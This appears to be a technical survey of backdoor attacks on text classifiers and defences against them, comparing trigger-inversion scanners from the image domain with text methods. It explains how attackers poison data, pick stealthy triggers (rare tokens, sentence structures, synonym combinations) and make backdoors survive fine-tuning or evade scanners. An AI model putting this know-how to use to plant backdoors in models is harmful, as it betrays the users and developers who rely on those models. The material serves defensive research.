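# Backdoor defences for text classifiers: trigger search, bound-scaling and constrained fine-tuning compared with image-domain methods

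## How a text backdoor is planted and how a defence is scored

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, a toxicity filter or a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker puts into the classifier during training. The backdoored model classifies ordinary text correctly, but when the text contains the trigger (a certain word, phrase or style of writing), the model outputs the target class, which the attacker chose, whatever the text means. If a spam filter's target class is "not spam", anyone who knows the trigger can use it to get spam past the filter.

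Researchers described the first backdoors in neural networks in 2017, for images. Text backdoors followed two years later, when Dai, Chen and Li (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, hid one in a sentiment classifier. Defences also came first for images, where defenders learned to search a trained classifier for its trigger and then train the model to stop responding to it. This search is harder on text because a pixel can take any brightness between dark and light, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, proposed bound-scaling to get around this.

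Attackers have an opening because few organisations train a language model from scratch; most download one and adapt it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, point out that an attacker could pose as a mirror site for a standard model, or offer a version supposedly specialised for some field. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning a dataset that the victim trains on.

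### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most of the early experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For each token, the model stores a vector of numbers called an embedding. It looks up the embeddings of the text's tokens, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for each class.

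The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. It is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, and it grows as the correct label's probability shrinks. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing which way each of the model's weights should move to reduce it, then moving all of them a little in that direction. Pre-training does this on a huge body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as several thousand film reviews, to turn the general language model into a classifier.

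### The poisoning objective

Let D be the clean training data, made of texts x with their correct labels y, and let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ. The attacker picks a trigger t and a target class y\*, and builds a second set D\* from texts x\* that contain t and carry the label y\*. Shen and colleagues write the attack as the minimisation of a sum, where ℓ is the loss on one example and E stands for an average:

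$$L(\theta) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; E_{(x^*,y^*)\sim D^*}\,\ell(f(x^*;\theta),\,y^*)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second ties the trigger to the target class. A model that outputs y\* for every input would minimise the second term alone, so Kurita and colleagues kept clean examples of the other class in their poisoning data to rule that out. With both terms in place, the training data contains negative reviews labelled negative and negative reviews with the trigger labelled positive. The trigger separates the two groups, so gradient descent trains the model to respond to it.

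If the attacker slips D\* into a dataset, the victim's normal training minimises both terms of this sum, even though nobody has written it down. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, and *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) gives its usual range as 1% to 20%.

Each term has a matching score. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

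$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y \neq y^*,\; f(x \text{ with } t) = y^*\}}{\#\{x : y \neq y^*\}}$$

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes the attacker's aim as high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. The success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since a positive review that stays positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. Even a clean model scores above zero. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative reviews, a clean model classified 4.2% of them as positive, presumably mostly reviews it would have misclassified anyway.

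An attacker who controls the training as well as the data can try to make the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues studied a victim who downloads poisoned weights and fine-tunes them on clean data, which might overwrite the backdoor. They added a penalty to the attacker's training that applies whenever the gradients of the poisoning loss and the fine-tuning loss point in opposing directions. When the attacker used a different set of film reviews in place of the victim's data, the ASR after the victim's fine-tuning was 14.5% with plain poisoning and 99.8% with the penalty.

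### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes examples from other classes, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target class. This is efficient but leaves evidence, because a person who reads the training data will find negative reviews labelled positive. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

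Clean-label poisoning teaches the trigger less effectively, because a model can classify a glowing review containing "mb" from its other words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted "mb" in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as a trigger for positive sentiment. They needed to poison 5% of the data with clean labels to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, but only 0.5% with dirty labels to reach 85%.

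*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes how an attacker can alter the target-class examples before adding the trigger, so that a classifier misclassifies them. Because their content no longer accounts for their label, a model trained on them has to learn the label from the trigger. This made the attack about ten times as efficient as the plain clean-label version.

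### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare word. Kurita and colleagues used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", for reasons that much later work has adopted. A common word would activate the backdoor on ordinary text and reveal it, and clean fine-tuning would soon overwrite its effect. A rare token hardly occurs in the fine-tuning data, so its embedding receives almost no gradient and stays where the attacker put it. Kurita and colleagues relied on this when they replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class. In *BadNL*, however, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) advise attackers to avoid rare words because a human reader notices a stray "bb".

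When the trigger is an ordinary phrase, its individual words look less odd. Dai and colleagues inserted whole sentences such as "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. With 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, their best trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 95%, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed close to the unpoisoned model's 84.5%.

A trigger can also be a sentence structure, as in *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), where a paraphrasing model rewrites each text so that it opens with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers chose this structure because it was the rarest of their candidates, at 0.01% of the training sentences. With the most common structure (32% of sentences), ASR on validation data fell from 97% to 89%, and clean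 accuracy also fell. So a syntactic trigger, like a word trigger, works best when it is rare in ordinary text. Style can be a trigger too, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry.

Synonym substitution changes some of a sentence's words but roughly keeps its meaning. In *Turn the Combination Lock*, Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021) change "Almost gags on its own gore" to "Practically gags around its own gore". The trigger is the combination of substitutes rather than any single one. They trained a second network alongside the victim model to choose the substitutes. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, this reached an ASR of 97%. A fixed rule that always took the rarest synonym reached 55%, so most of the attack's strength seems to come from the learned choice.

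The last kind of trigger is a phrase that works only when complete. A model that has learned to respond to a sentence often responds to fragments of it as well, so innocent users set off the backdoor by accident. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed a backdoor to fire only if every trigger word is present. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the attacker trains on texts with the full trigger and the target label, and also on texts that contain only part of the trigger and keep their correct labels. The partial-trigger texts in effect add a third term to the objective that penalises any response to an incomplete phrase. The attacker changes only the embeddings of the trigger words.

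People spot some of these triggers much more easily than others. In the *Hidden Killer* experiments, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which had been altered by a machine. The annotators' F1 score for identifying the triggered sentences, where 100 is perfect, was 87 for the inserted sentence, 73 for rare nonsense words and 10 for the changed structure. The inserted sentence was easier to spot than the nonsense words, perhaps because annotators kept seeing the same one.

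The older triggers are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests against rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the subordinate-clause structure, with 10% of the non-target examples poisoned.

### One attack in numbers

In a small example, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a compact language model, on film reviews from the IMDB website. Each input is a review followed by the question "What is the sentiment of the review?", and the model answers with one token, "positive" or "negative". A language model that may answer only from a fixed list like this is a classifier.

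Li and colleagues added the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" to the end of 0.5% of the negative training examples and changed their labels to positive. They fine-tuned one model on the poisoned data and another on clean data. The poisoned model's ASR on the IMDB test set was 100%, meaning it classified every negative review as positive when the phrase followed it. Its clean accuracy was 90.9%, against 92% for the clean model. The phrase contains nothing positive and is polite, slightly stilted English that a person might well type into a chat window.

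To recognise the 1.1-point drop in accuracy, a buyer would have to know what the model should have scored, which takes a clean model of the same type trained on the same data. A buyer who had that clean model would use it instead. An accuracy test measures the first term of the objective, which the attacker minimised just as an honest developer would. The second term concerns only inputs with the trigger, and a normal test set has practically none.

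The loss also does not always appear. The same researchers trained ten clean and ten backdoored copies of Flan-T5-small on a set of Yahoo questions sorted into seven topics. The clean copies averaged 79.8% accuracy, and those with "Tell me seriously" as a dirty-label trigger averaged 80.2%. Small test sets also make the loss hard to detect, since an accuracy near 91% on 50 examples has a standard error of about four points, several times the gap in question.

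Some backdoors do noticeably lower clean accuracy. Ten copies of the larger Qwen3-4B with "mb" as a dirty-label trigger averaged 92.4% on SST-2, against 95.9% for clean copies, with a spread of six points between runs, so some of them were probably visibly damaged. On the Enron emails, a spam-detection dataset, *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports that the plain clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 poisoned examples and lowered accuracy considerably. But these attacks are clumsy, and attackers can check for such damage before they release anything. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues chose the poisoning rate that gave the highest ASR while keeping the loss of clean accuracy under two points.

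### The defender's position

In most work on scanning and removal, the defender has full access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. Shen and colleagues scanned with 20 examples and Li and colleagues with 50. The defender does not have the poisoned training data and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor.

Researchers disagree about whether the defender should also have other models already known to be clean or backdoored. Shen and colleagues used such models to set the threshold above which their scanner clears a model. Li and colleagues allow none, arguing that a defender who has a clean model for the task doesn't need a scanner.

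From this position a defender can attempt three tasks. One is filtering, in which a program inspects each incoming text while the model is in use and deletes or rewrites whatever looks like a trigger. The filter ONION, for example, removes words that make a sentence improbable. A filter is scored by how far it lowers ASR and how much clean accuracy is lost. That loss can be serious. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues translated each SST-2 sentence into Chinese and back before giving it to BERT. This halved the ASR of a rare-word trigger, from 100% to 50%, but it also lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by seven points, and they judged it impractical.

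Scanning tests whether a trained model has a backdoor, without access to any triggered text. Scanners are therefore scored on models rather than sentences. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Li and colleagues count a detection only if the scanner also identifies the right target class. Shen and colleagues mostly report a single accuracy figure for a collection in which about half the models have backdoors. This figure can mislead, because a scanner that flagged every model would score about 50%, and because backdoors are presumably much rarer outside the laboratory. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 clean ones.

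Small samples are the other difficulty. Li and colleagues tested each setting on ten backdoored and ten clean models. With a sample that small, a scanner with a true detection rate of 74% would catch all ten backdoored models about one time in twenty. For scanners that also rebuild the trigger, they report token recall, the share of the true trigger's tokens that appear in the rebuilt trigger.

Removal means further training that breaks the link between trigger and target class. It is again scored by ASR and clean accuracy, measured before and after. ASR has to be measured with the attacker's real trigger, since a model can stop responding to an inexact reconstruction but still respond to the original. The best result to expect is not zero but an ASR near that of a clean model, such as the 4.2% that Kurita and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues would run removal only on models that a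 scanner has flagged, because it can lower clean accuracy, and after a false alarm that loss brings no benefit.

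## Image classifiers from 2017: finding a backdoor by rebuilding a small patch

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by dirty-label poisoning. They first attacked a handwritten digit classifier. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal images of digits. They trained a network for each of the 90 pairs of true digit and attacker's chosen digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. On images with the trigger, the networks failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time.

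Gu and colleagues then backdoored a classifier of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. When the square was added to stop signs, the network classified 90% of them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

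This backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. They then retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network with no backdoor. An attacker could strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights leading into the sticker neurons by 20 before releasing the network, which lowered the backdoored network's accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the sticker.

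### Searching for the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find such a backdoor without having seen the sticker. Getting a clean network to classify pictures of every other sign as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the pictures, whereas a backdoored network needs no more than the sticker. So for each class, the defender can find the smallest patch that makes the network assign images from all the other classes to it, then check whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

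The search has two unknowns. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel of the image, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there. For the pixel in row i and column j, and colour channel c, the stamped image x′ is:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was, and at 0.3 the result is 30% pattern and 70% image. A real sticker needs only 0 and 1, but the search also uses the values in between so that gradient descent can fade a pixel of the patch in or out gradually.

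For a suspected target class y_t, the defender keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the mask and the pattern to minimise:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; E_{x \in X}\,\ell(f(x'),\,y_t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

Here X is the defender's set of clean images. The first term is the inversion loss, which is low when the patch sends most of these images to the class y_t. The second term penalises the total size of the mask. Without this penalty, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, which would work on a clean network too.

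The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it shrinks the mask, but if it is too high, the patch no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search to keep the patch working on more than 99% of the clean images. They lower λ when the success rate is below this target, and raise it when the rate is above the target so that the mask is no larger than it needs to be. Because every class has to meet the same success rate, the defender can compare the final mask sizes. Bound-scaling, the 2022 text method, uses a similar rule to control a different quantity.

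### Deciding whether one patch is too small

The search produces one mask size per class. Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with mask sizes of 110, 90, 130, 80, 120, 100 and 20. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 10, 10, 30, 20, 20, 0 and 80, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 20. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then:

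$$\frac{|20 - 100|}{1.4826 \times 20} = 2.7$$

Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, so it would report this class as the target of a backdoor. The next smallest mask, at 80, has an index of only 0.7. A standard deviation would work less well here because the one very small mask would inflate it, making that mask look less unusual.

The cut-off of 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence for a single class, but a scan tests every class and reports the most extreme, so the cut-off alone doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. If the mask sizes of ten clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about one time in five.

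### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean counterpart of each. They made four with the *BadNets* method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers from the earlier Trojan Attack, whose inventors designed the trigger to excite chosen neurons. In all six, the trigger worked on at least 97% of images.

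The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. In four of the six backdoored networks, the test flagged only the true target class. It also flagged one other class in one of the Trojan Attack networks, and 23 others in the YouTube face recogniser, which has 1,283 classes. Twelve networks are too few to estimate an error rate.

The rebuilt patches worked at least as well as the attackers' own, with success rates above 97.5%. They were often much smaller, as the mask sizes measured by Wang and colleagues show:

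| Network | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Rebuilt trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Public figures' faces | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four *BadNets* networks, the rebuilt patch appeared in the same corner as the original. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. The search finds the smallest patch that the network responds to, which needn't be the one the attacker used. Any such patch is enough for detection, but the difference matters more when the defender uses the rebuilt trigger to remove the backdoor.

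The method is slow when there are many classes. A full scan of the YouTube network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or about 15 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by running every search for a few steps, then continuing only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of 100 others.

### Where the search or the test fails

Large triggers are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on the traffic sign images, which are 32 pixels wide. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the rebuilt patch was no smaller than those for the clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below the cut-off. The limit depends on how large a patch a clean class needs, and was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces.

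An attacker can also plant separate backdoors for several classes. The outlier test relies on most classes being clean, and on the traffic signs it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still worked, giving every backdoored class a smaller mask than any clean one, and a person could have recognised the triggers by looking at the rebuilt patches.

When nine squares in different positions all made the network predict the same class, one scan found only one of them. The researchers had to scan and repair the network three times to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. A backdoor that works only on images from one class, such as stop signs, is also hard to find, because the standard search looks for a patch that works on images from every class. The defender can instead search each pair of source and target classes, but a network with 43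 classes then needs about 1,800 searches rather than 43.

### Three things the method needs

Neural Cleanse depends on continuous pixels because every small step of gradient descent must produce an image the network can classify. The network's output must also change smoothly enough to guide those steps towards the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes the results of a US research programme on detecting backdoors, explains why it usually does. A backdoored network's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, so a gradient search can approach the trigger from some distance away.

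The method also needs a measure of trigger size that separates planted triggers from natural ones. The sum of the mask values works well for stickers, because attackers want them to be small, while moving images into a clean class takes a large patch. It works badly for a trigger that changes the whole image slightly, such as a colour filter, because the mask then covers every pixel even though a person would hardly notice the change.

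Finally, the test only works if there are enough classes for an outlier to stand out. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes. Both masks then have an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, even if one is a hundred times smaller than the other, so the test can never flag either. With three classes, the test can flag a mask only a little smaller than the others. Mask sizes of 80, 100 and 105 would give the smallest an index of 2.7, the same as the mask of 20 in the earlier example.

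### Triggers that are not patches

Later attackers used triggers that broke the assumption about size. Some applied a photo filter of the kind found on Instagram, some warped the image slightly, and some reduced the number of colour levels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, tried to cover all of these with one search. They observed that a trigger spread over every pixel may be a small, fixed change once the image has been converted into some other representation. They therefore put a conversion φ and its inverse around the stamping formula:

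$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot t\big)$$

Here ⊙ is element-wise multiplication and t is the pattern. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know the right φ, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another to act as its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

Such a flexible search could turn any image into a picture of the target class, so UNICORN restricts it. Converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image, the mask may cover only 10% of the converted image, and the result must look similar to the original. The network must also still output the target class when a small share of its internal activations, 10% by default, comes from a stamped image and the rest from a different, clean image. A patch that passes this test is overriding the image's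 content, as a real trigger does. On one network, removing this last restriction lowered the average success rate of the rebuilt triggers from 94% to 65%.

Across eight attacks and nine types of network, UNICORN's rebuilt triggers had an average success rate of 95.6%. Wang and colleagues compared it with Neural Cleanse on one of these networks, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For an ordinary patch, UNICORN's success rate was 99.6% and Neural Cleanse's was 92.4%. For a warping trigger, the rates were 99.95% and 61.9%. These figures all come from networks known to have a backdoor, so they don't measure how often either method would raise a false alarm on a clean one, which is the obvious worry with a more flexible search. The researchers left text for future work.

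### Detection without rebuilding the trigger

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) looks for a backdoor without needing to know what the trigger looks like. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. For each class, MM-BD starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to find an image that maximises the class's margin. The image doesn't have to resemble a real one or contain a patch, and the defender needs no clean images.

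The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large maximum margin, because the trigger is identical in every poisoned example while real birds or cars vary. The network overfits to the repeated trigger. The researchers illustrate this with a linear classifier, where the logit of class c is the product of a weight vector w_c and the input. Suppose training gives every example, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x from class s, and add a trigger v that leads to the target class t. Then:

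$$w_t \cdot (x+v) - w_s \cdot (x+v) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves:

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to overcome the evidence for the true class and then favour the target class by a margin, so its effect on the classifier's output must be at least twice what an ordinary image needs. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because deep networks aren't linear.

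MM-BD also uses a different outlier test. It sets aside the largest of the K margins, fits a probability distribution to the others, and computes the share H of that distribution that lies below the largest margin. The p-value is 1 − H^(K−1), and a value below 0.05 counts as a detection. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the fitted distribution has a p-value of about 0.09 and passes as clean, but one above 99.5% has a p-value of about 0.04 and is flagged. Because of the exponent, the largest margin must be more extreme to be flagged when there are more classes, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a fixed cut-off.

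Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with Neural Cleanse and several other scanners on CIFAR-10. They trained 30 clean networks and 30 for each kind of backdoor, and counted a detection only if the scanner also named the right target class. For triggers that work on images from every other class, the results were:

| | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 97% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 77% | 100% |
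| Semi-transparent noisy patch | 33% | 100% |
| Slight change to one pixel | 37% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100% | 90% |
| False alarms on clean networks | 43% | 13% |

Neural Cleanse detected the patch it was designed for and missed most of the semi-transparent ones. PT-RED, a scanner that searches for a faint change added to the image, detected 97% of the chessboards and every one-pixel trigger, but only 13% of the *BadNets* patches. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would have to run several such scanners, and their false alarms would add up.

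The original Neural Cleanse experiments had no false alarms, but the later comparison found a rate of 43%. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the original experiments searched with the whole training set and the comparison allowed ten images per class. The comparison also comes from the paper proposing MM-BD, a rival method, although the paper reports choosing the best threshold for each competitor. Even so, 13 false alarms among 30 clean networks are unlikely to be just bad luck. MM-BD was also faster, taking 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network against 308 for Neural Cleanse.

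MM-BD was less reliable in some settings. When the trigger worked only on images from a single class, its detection rate was between 77% and 90%. It also did worse on weakly planted backdoors, detecting 6 of 10 networks when 1.5% clean-label poisoning gave the attacker a 65% success rate. On classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, it detected 7 of 10 backdoored networks and flagged 2 of 10 clean ones, perhaps because even clean point-cloud classifiers have natural patterns that push many inputs into one class. The researchers also warn that its gradient search may perform poorly on language, and suggest genetic algorithms as a possible substitute.

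### Image scanning in 2025 and 2026

Recent image scanners still follow the 2019 plan of running one search per class and then testing for an outlier. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this plan to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. It assumes that a customer pays another company to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and that this company plants the backdoor. For each class on a list of possible targets, the scanner looks for a faint change to the image that gives that class a large margin over the others. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the classifier's subject area, so the defender no longer has to collect correctly labelled examples.

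Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, argue that scanners of this kind commonly fail in two ways. First, if the attacker poisons very few examples, the trigger can work well but leave too weak a trace to make the target class an outlier. Second, some classes are so distinctive that they produce extreme values without a backdoor, which causes false alarms in clean networks and can hide the real target class in backdoored ones.

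Yang and colleagues also designed an attack that is harder for these scanners to detect. In ordinary dirty-label poisoning, a trigger meant for one source class tends to work on images from other classes too. Their attack also adds the trigger to images from those other classes but keeps their labels correct, so the network learns to ignore the trigger on them. Their defence, class subspace orthogonalisation, penalises candidate triggers that resemble the suspected class's own features. Li and colleagues later adapted this defence to language models.

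## Text classifiers from 2019: why the image search failed and what was tried first

Text classifiers meet none of the three conditions that Neural Cleanse depends on. Their input is discrete, a search cannot shrink a one-word trigger, and many of them have only two classes. There are also too many possible triggers to test them all, and some ordinary words push even a clean model strongly towards one class. Each of the first text defences worked around some of these problems but not others.

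### The gradient stops at the lookup table

BERT receives each token as an integer, its position in the vocabulary, and uses that integer to look up a row in a table of embeddings. Every step after the lookup is differentiable, so gradient descent can compute how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly. But it can't trace that change back through the lookup to the token, because a token's number can't change by a fraction, such as from 2,126 ("way") to 2,126.1.

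A defender could skip the table and search for an embedding directly. In 2022, *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, tested this on a backdoored model from the TrojAI programme whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that sent all 20 clean sentences to the target class, but the word with the closest embedding, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them.

Each BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so the 30,522 embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a very large space. Shen and colleagues point out that training uses only those points, which leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere largely undefined. Many meaningless vectors therefore cause misclassification as effectively as the trigger does.

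Another way to get gradients past the embedding lookup is to write each token as a vector t with one entry per vocabulary item, set to 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. If M is the embedding table, the product tM gives the same row as the lookup, and gradients can pass through the multiplication. During the search, however, the entries of t become fractions, so the result is a blend of many tokens' embeddings.

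Liu and colleagues tried this on the "immensity" model with GBDA, an existing method for generating adversarial text, which keeps the weights in each vector summing to 1. BERT splits "immensity" into three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity", so they gave the search three positions to fill. The same three tokens, "im", "van" and "duty", got the largest weights in every position. They then tested combinations of the ten highest-ranked tokens from each position, and none worked on more than 70% of the sentences, while the real trigger worked on all of them.

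### Too many combinations to test

Without a usable gradient, a defender could test every token, which is practical for one-token triggers. Adding each of BERT's 30,522 tokens to 20 sentences takes about 610,000 classifications, or ten minutes at 1,000 a second. At the same speed, testing every pair would take seven months, and testing all of the roughly 2.8 × 10¹³ triples would take 18,000 years. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens.

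A full search of single tokens would therefore include "mb" but not "immensity", although a reader sees each as one word. Newer language models have larger vocabularies, which Li and colleagues put at up to about 150,000 tokens. That gives more than 3 quadrillion triples, over a hundred times as many as for BERT.

### Nothing to shrink and nothing to compare

Neural Cleanse holds the success rate fixed and compares mask sizes, but text has no equivalent of the mask. The number of tokens in a trigger changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually, and a one-token trigger can't be shortened at all. Starting with a long trigger and cutting it down doesn't work well either. Liu and colleagues note that an optimiser can easily find a long string of words that makes even a clean model assign every review to one class.

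Text scanners therefore tend to fix the length of the candidate trigger and compare how well it works. Shen and colleagues assume that, in a backdoored model, the lowest inversion loss for the true target class should be far below the lowest loss for any other class, and far below the lowest loss the same search can reach in a clean model.

With only two classes, the first comparison has the same problem as the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, because there is no group of normal classes for judging whether a gap is unusually large. The second comparison works with any number of classes, but it takes its normal values from clean models, which a defender may not have.

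### Class words

A sentiment classifier should respond strongly to "awful" even when it has no backdoor. When Li and colleagues ranked single tokens by their effect on a clean model, words such as "loves" and "awful" ranked highest. These class words can make a scan flag a clean model as backdoored, and they can outrank the real trigger when a model does have a backdoor.

Attackers have little reason to use words associated with a class as triggers. Li and colleagues give the example of "magnificent", which would stand out in a negative product review. A defender might therefore remove all such words from the search in advance, but most subjects have no complete list. There are published lexicons for sentiment, but someone would have to write the list for a classifier of news topics or support tickets, and some of the words are hard to guess.

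### Universal adversarial triggers: replacing one token at a time

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of tokens that would make a clean model fail on any input. Their search, known as UAT, was not meant to find backdoors, but it minimises the same quantity as trigger inversion, and defenders later borrowed it for scanning.

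The search starts with a neutral string such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss toward the target class with respect to the embedding e_i of each trigger token, averaged over the batch. It then estimates the effect of replacing that token with every other token in the vocabulary V, and picks the one with the lowest value:

$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e' - e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L$$

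This is a first-order estimate, so it treats the loss as having a constant slope around the current token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token was at (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient there was (−1, 2). A token at (0.9, 0.0) differs from the current one by (0.7, −0.1), and the dot product of that difference with the gradient gives an estimated change in loss of −0.7 − 0.2 = −0.9. For a token at (0.1, 0.5) the estimate is +0.9, so the search would not select it. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token, which takes less compute than running the model once.

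The slope is only an approximation, so UAT runs the model with each of the 20 best candidates for a position and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It then moves on to the next position, and repeats the process until the string stops improving. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embedding a small step down the gradient and then taking the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly.

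Every string UAT tests consists of real tokens, so it avoids meaningless vectors. It also tests fewer combinations, because it runs the model on 20 candidates per position instead of 30,522. But it can only choose those candidates using the local slope. The slope around the embedding of "the" may hold little information about a rare token far away, even one that would strongly change the model's output.

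Results on clean models show how serious the problem of class words is. Wallace and colleagues used a lexicon to exclude sentiment words, but UAT still found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this string to the front of positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy fell further with longer strings. On positive reviews, it dropped to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

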